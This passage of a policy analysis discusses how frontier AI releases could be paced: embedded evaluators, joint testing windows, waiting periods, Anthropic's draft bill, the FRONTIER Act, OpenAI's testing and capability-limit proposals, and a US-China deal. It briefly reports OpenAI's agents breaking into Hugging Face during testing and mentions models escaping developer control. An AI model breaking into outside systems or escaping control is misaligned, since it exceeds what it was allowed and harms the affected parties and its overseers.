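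Embedding evaluators would help with METR's problem of relying largely on what Anthropic chose to supply. They could also tell when a model was ready and whether the company had kept to an agreed wait, which A and B could not see. But people who work beside a company's staff for months may come to share its views. Parekh compares the idea to bank supervision, and a regulator could copy a precaution used there by moving evaluators between companies every year or so.

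Testing a model before internal use deals with harm that a release window comes too late to prevent. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing them, and one of the models involved was unreleased. California's law already requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from internal use. The summaries are due every three months by default, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessments, according to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 42 days after staff began using it, so a similar model could go from first internal use to use by outside partners between two reports. LawAI also thinks the Hugging Face break-in probably fell below the law's threshold for reporting a "critical safety incident".

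In a joint window, developers with comparable models would submit them to the same evaluators at the same time and would not release them before a shared date. If a jailbreak worked on one model, the evaluators could warn the other developers, much as CERT/CC warns every vendor whose products share a flaw. When several developers are level, this is the only design that could keep a capability from attackers. A statement that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September urged frontier developers to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify.

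Timing would be the hard part. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came out two days apart, so a joint testing window would have delayed Anthropic very little. Gemini 4 Argon followed 42 days after Fable 5.1, and Anthropic would probably not have agreed to wait for it. A workable rule might let a second developer join a testing window only during its first week. Competition authorities may also object to rivals agreeing on release dates, so a government would be a safer organiser than the companies.

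Testing after release can't prevent an early mistake, but it covers developers that refuse to cooperate if anyone can download their models. It also supplies the evidence for deciding whether a rival's model should end another developer's window. For that, CAISI would need to consistently test models as quickly as it tested Kimi K3.

Defenders can harden their systems without waiting for a new model by searching their code with models that are already public. The repairs stay in place whatever rival developers release. According to Parekh, Anthropic has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems, using its models for much of the search. Open-source projects lack the people to do the same, but a government could pay for extra maintainers without needing AI developers to agree.

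### What would Amodei's plan require?

Amodei's essay of 30 November combines several of these designs in five principles for legislation. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would have to test the models. The government could stop a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. The third principle is embedded evaluators, and the other two would limit how quickly AI can improve AI and how quickly the whole industry advances.

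Under the plan, a company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. Parekh, citing Reuters, puts the proposed wait at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security work.

This wait restricts one use of the model and, unlike a testing window, doesn't by itself delay the public release. It could still be very useful for testing, because evaluators would get two or three months to study a model before the developer used it to build the next one, even if a rival's launch had led the developer to release it early. New models would also arrive more slowly, which would give defenders more time between jumps in hacking ability. The wait wouldn't keep the current model from attackers.

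The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days is consistent with the incentive problem. Amodei notes that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waited 90 days alone could lose its whole lead. A law that bound every frontier developer would delay each of them by the same 90 days. The law would also have to bind customers, or a competitor could buy access to the new model and use it for its own research while the model's developer waited.

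A binding wait that preserves everyone's position appeals most to whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei about the race to the bottom but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considered even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so other companies would gain too little safety by copying them.

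Karpf's objection is a good reason for a government to set the rules and choose the testers, but not a reason to reject a shared wait. Amodei also says nobody should rely on self-regulation alone. He wants a defined procedure for blocking models so that officials cannot act arbitrarily or in secret. Such a procedure would have been useful in June, when Anthropic lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with little explanation.

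Some people doubt that rivals would join. Scientific American quoted a sceptic who thought Elon Musk "would never slow down". Karpf reported that Musk responded favourably to Amodei's first essay in September, but praising a slowdown does not commit him to one. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that OpenAI would struggle to get all the frontier developers to agree on a method.

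### Anthropic's draft bill and the FRONTIER Act

Six weeks before Amodei's essay, Politico had published a much weaker proposal, a confidential bill that Anthropic was showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

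Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reported that the court wouldn't have to defer to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

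Parity would make the government's case even harder to win. A developer could argue that blocking its model would prevent no harm, because attackers could do the same damage with a rival's. If two developers made that argument about each other's models, the court might leave both on the market. A better rule would let the government act against all comparable models in one case.

Under the draft, evaluators would also need no licence and have no standards to meet, so Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. A developer worried about a rival's launch would have a strong incentive to choose such an audit. Licensing would reduce this problem, and having the government assign evaluators would largely remove it.

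Hashim praised some of the draft, including its measures on company security and on AI that automates AI research. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said the draft left out some ideas the company supports because they were so new (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Cimino also promised to revise the part that overrides state laws. In June Anthropic had accepted such an override only if the federal law was at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework (Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*). By November Amodei wanted federal law to be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. The November plan also addresses several of the criticisms by calling for licensed testers and a power to block training, though it is an essay rather than a bill like the draft.

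Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, the main bill on frontier AI already before Congress. Its sponsors include Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that they took its contents from a broader draft and introduced it on 23 July. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), larger developers would have heavier duties, including publishing information about their models, assessing and managing catastrophic risks, reporting incidents and undergoing independent audits. Unlike Anthropic's draft, the bill sets requirements for the auditors.

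Audits and reports would help check how a developer works and would bind competitors equally. But the sponsors' summary lists no fixed wait before release, so the act would do little to give defenders a head start. After the Hugging Face break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). That language would address internal testing, where a release window cannot help.

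The act would also override state laws on frontier AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group said the June draft the act came from did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 AI bills that passed committees over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September. Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that Democrats would try to regulate AI, but he expected the administration to veto whatever they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might now cooperate.

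### OpenAI's test without a veto

In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal law that would require CAISI to evaluate each frontier model before release but wouldn't let it block the release. If CAISI missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the requirement would therefore be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. Khan also notes that evaluators have no agreed way to measure some of the risks OpenAI lists, including loss of control.

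The plan solves part of the incentive problem, because every frontier developer would have to take the same test. Its deadline works like an embargo's and stops the government from delaying a model indefinitely. But level developers tend to release at about the same time, so CAISI would be busiest when its results mattered most. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released at least five models. If CAISI could finish only three evaluations on time, at least two of those models would be released without one. The law could avoid this by counting the deadline from when CAISI had staff available, though a developer would then be less certain of its launch date.

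Even when a test can't block a release, a bad result might persuade the developer to add a safeguard, especially if CAISI published it or customers asked to see it. But a bad result would do much less to keep a dangerous capability from attackers, because a developer in a close race could release the model anyway.

### Could developers agree on a limit to capability?

In November OpenAI proposed a more ambitious agreement. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to set common limits on how capable models become, and to pass each limit only after reaching a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Altman and Brockman made a similar case in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed their principles as a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

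Pachocki's main metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text. The model assigns a probability to each possible token, and its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, if the logarithms are natural. A loss of 0.99, about the level of OpenAI's models at GPT-3.5, means a perplexity of 2.7, as if the model were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. A loss of 0.76, at which models began to solve open mathematical problems, means a perplexity of 2.1. Pachocki expects further major abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70.

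A single number would make a shared rule much easier to enforce, but loss per token is hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one splits the passage into 1,300 tokens, its loss per token is 0.77. If the other splits it into 1,700, its loss per token is 0.59, and it alone appears to have crossed a limit of 0.68. Dividing the total loss by the number of letters instead would fix this particular problem.

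Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan raised two further objections on 4 December, according to The Rupture Brief. The first is that each company measures perplexity on its own private code, so the results aren't comparable. A common test text, which a body such as CAISI could keep secret, would largely solve that. The second, more serious objection is that perplexity measures a model after pretraining, and developers now add much of its ability later by reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. If an agreement capped only pretraining, developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

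Both objections also apply to a rule that ends a testing window when a comparable rival appears. Testers should therefore compare finished models on the dangerous tasks themselves. Perplexity could still serve as an early warning, since a developer can measure it before post-training begins and tell evaluators that a much stronger model is coming.

### Bringing Chinese developers inside the rule

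For American developers, the third developer in the payoff example is most likely Chinese. Amodei's September essay proposed a deal with China that would ban some dangerous uses of AI, require tests before release and limit the use of AI to improve AI. The deal would also let the two countries pause development together if the risks became too high. At the same time, he wants the United States to keep advanced chips from China and stop Chinese companies from copying American models.

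LawAI sees a conflict between these aims. China is short of chips, so better algorithms are its main hope of catching up, and AI-assisted research is a quick way to find them. If China agreed to limit that research while the chip controls stayed in place, it would accept permanent second place. LawAI therefore proposes that the United States offer equal access to chips in exchange for a shared limit on the pace of development. It compares this to the Cold War agreements that left the United States and the Soviet Union with roughly equal numbers of nuclear weapons.

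This is a persuasive account of why China would refuse a one-sided deal. A fair deal would be harder to verify than a nuclear arms treaty, because inspectors can count warheads more easily than they can tell what a company's AI agents are researching. If the offer gave Chinese developers enough chips to serve their own users, they might be more willing to hold weights back for testing. But they would also catch up sooner, which would leave American developers with fewer exclusive days whenever the agreement broke down.

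The White House took a smaller step in September, when it moved to establish an incident-reporting hotline with China. Amodei welcomed this in his November essay. A hotline can't make anyone delay a release. But if a report showed that attackers were using a new ability, both governments could respond by giving defenders wider access immediately, just as signs of an attack end an embargo early.

The two countries would first have to agree on which incidents to report. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposes common reporting procedures for this kind of cooperation, but they may take a long time to settle. Khan notes that the United States still has not settled what counts as a reportable cyber incident under a law Congress passed in 2022.
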